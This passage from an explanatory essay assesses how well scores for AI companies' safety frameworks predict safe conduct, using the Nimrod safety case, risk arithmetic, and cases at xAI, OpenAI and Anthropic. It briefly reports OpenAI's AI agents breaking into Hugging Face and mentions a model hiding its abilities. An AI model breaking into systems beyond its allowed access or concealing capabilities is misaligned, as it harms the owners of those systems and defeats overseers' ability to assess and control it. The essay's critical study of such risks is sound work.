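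A rubric would probably have missed this problem, because a company could get full marks for "publishes a safety case" with the same faulty premise. To find the fault, someone has to examine the premise itself. The review took about four person-months for one argument about one model. A company that released four models a year and wrote safety cases on four risks for each model would need 16 such reviews, or more than five years of one person's work.

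Even then, outsiders might not know whether the argument affected any decision. The reviewers couldn't tell whether Google DeepMind used its safety case in deciding to deploy Gemini 2.5 or wrote it only as research.

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety in other industries, think AI researchers use the term "safety case" without adopting enough of the method. In those industries, engineers begin the safety case when they start designing the system and maintain it until the system goes out of use. AI safety cases mostly cover the decision to deploy. An aircraft engine is safe to use because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and tests near the end are only part of the evidence. A similar safety case for AI might explain which dangerous material the company removed from the training data, or why it rejected a design whose reasoning would be harder to monitor.

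This criticism seems right, though it will be hard to act on. Engineers understand how a change to an engine affects its strength much better than AI developers understand how a change in training affects a model's goals. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) acknowledges that the field has no established method for writing these arguments and no agreed standard for judging them. Once models have seriously dangerous abilities, a good safety case may require major scientific breakthroughs. A company that can't yet make the case for such a model at least learns that it can't show the model is safe, which is important to know if it's willing to wait until it can.

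### The Nimrod safety case

Older industries have produced terrible safety cases too. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, drawn up by its manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), an inquiry for the UK government, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" that "missed the key dangers".

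According to extracts from the inquiry in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, the Nimrod safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000. The main problem was that the people involved assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they were documenting a conclusion they had already reached.

The Nimrod safety case might have scored quite well on a procedural checklist, because it had responsible organisations, an independent adviser, a budget and a finished document. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for safety cases that only confirm what everyone already believes. An AI company could easily make the same mistake by reasoning that because its last five models caused no disaster, the sixth will be safe.

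The inquiry still found, in a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, that a safety case drawn up with proper skill and care would have identified the fire risks and prevented the loss. The Ministry of Defence accepted 80 of the inquiry's 84 recommendations, including Haddon-Cave's call for a new approach to safety cases. An AI grader should therefore ask what a safety case's authors did to prove themselves wrong. A safety case that lists its reviewers' objections, and what the company changed in response, deserves more trust than one that records no disagreement.

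### Do good scores predict fewer disasters?

The most convincing evidence for a rubric would be that companies with higher scores have fewer disasters. Researchers can look for similar evidence in ordinary workplaces, where injuries are common enough to count. They could compare injury rates at factories with and without a certified safety management system, before and after certification. The comparison before certification matters because careful managers may be more likely to seek a certificate, so certified factories could have fewer injuries even if certification had no effect.

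Catastrophes are too rare for companies' records to show reliably whether good frameworks reduce risk. Suppose six AI companies have good frameworks and each has a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, while six others have poor frameworks and a 1% chance each. The good frameworks halve the risk. But after ten years, there is about a 40% chance that none of the twelve companies has caused a catastrophe, in which case the two groups would have identical records. If there has been exactly one catastrophe, the chance that it happened at a company with a good framework is about one in three.

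Success in preventing common injuries would also prove little about preventing rare disasters. A procedure that makes workers wear helmets could reduce injuries every month without changing the chance of an explosion. Similarly, an AI company might become very good at blocking everyday misuse, which it sees constantly, and remain unprepared for a model that hides its abilities.

### Scores and conduct

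Graders can look at how companies behave instead, since broken promises are more common than catastrophes. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI broke its promise to share test results when it released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the usual safety documentation. Yet xAI scored 75%, the joint highest mark, for its commitment to tell the public about risks.

Only a draft of xAI's framework existed when Grok 4 came out, and the company published the final version a month later. Collman and colleagues quote the draft as saying that xAI expected it to apply to "future models not currently in development". If xAI was already developing Grok 4 when it wrote that in February, it could argue that the draft didn't cover the model. Even so, a high mark for promising transparency evidently doesn't guarantee that a company will be transparent.

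OpenAI came second in Stelling and colleagues' study, with 33%, and had the highest score for measures against loss of control. In July 2026, its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, the kind of event that such measures should help to prevent. The graded framework was still in force at the time, so a change of version can't explain the break-in.

OpenAI had the best score on loss of control and still had the incident, but that score was only 30%. It seems more accurate to read the score as a fair warning than to conclude that the ranking failed. This is a reason to pay more attention to how low a score is than to which company came first. OpenAI also builds some of the most capable models, so it has more opportunities for this kind of failure. A company with weaker models might have no such incidents despite a much worse framework.

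OpenAI's handling of its model Astra tests one rule in its framework. According to the summary in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, OpenAI must halt further development of a model at the "Critical" level until its safeguards and security controls meet a Critical standard. OpenAI declared that Astra had reached that level, which counts in the company's favour because a developer that wanted to avoid the halt could have found reasons to doubt the results.

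Whether OpenAI obeyed the rest of the rule depends on what work it stopped, when it resumed, and whether the new safeguards met the standard by then. OpenAI's own leaders decide whether the safeguards meet the standard, so they could follow the rule exactly and still approve safeguards that are too weak. Good conduct therefore can't fully show that the framework is adequate either.

When a company pauses a training run after an incident, outsiders learn that it can stop and was willing to at least once. They also need to know whether its framework required the pause. A company that stops because of bad publicity may carry on the next time if the only warning is a test result that nobody outside the company has seen.

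Counting known lapses would also be unfair to companies that disclose them. Anthropic, which had the highest score, published the lapses it found in its own 2024 review. A company that never reviewed itself would have had nothing to disclose. If graders treated every admitted lapse as evidence of a bad framework, companies would soon stop admitting them.

A few cases like these can disprove a strong claim, such as that companies with good scores always keep their promises. They can also show how a framework fails, for example when a draft doesn't make clear which models it covers. They can't show whether higher scores make lapses less likely, because that would require a record of the promises each company kept as well as the ones it broke, and nobody outside the companies has one.

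The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also describes the frameworks' effectiveness as uncertain, though it calls them the most detailed form of voluntary risk management that AI companies currently use. It says they can be useful for risks with a credible pathway to harm but may not be enough on their own, and that a lot depends on how well companies carry them out. The report also notes a lack of good evidence on how far companies keep their voluntary commitments and what prevents them from doing so. It says it's too early to assess in detail whether the new laws on frameworks have changed that.
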